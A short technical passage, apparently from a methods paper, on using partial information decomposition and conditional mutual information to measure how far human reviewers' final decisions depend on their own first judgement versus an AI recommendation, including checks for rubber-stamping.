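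For a yes-or-no question, plotting the payoff at every threshold shows the same difference and which users it affects. With ten possible diagnoses, there is no single threshold to vary, so a decomposition can be a useful summary if the log is large enough.

PID can also help when Y never becomes known but the log contains H. I(H;D|A) measures how much the final decision depends on the reviewer's first judgement once the recommendation is fixed. Unlike the responsibility score, it does not count departures unrelated to that judgement. PID with D as the target would split this dependence into the part that only H provides and the part that comes from H and A in combination, which could be useful to a researcher studying how people weigh advice. An auditor checking for rubber-stamping would learn more from a sample of cases with known answers.
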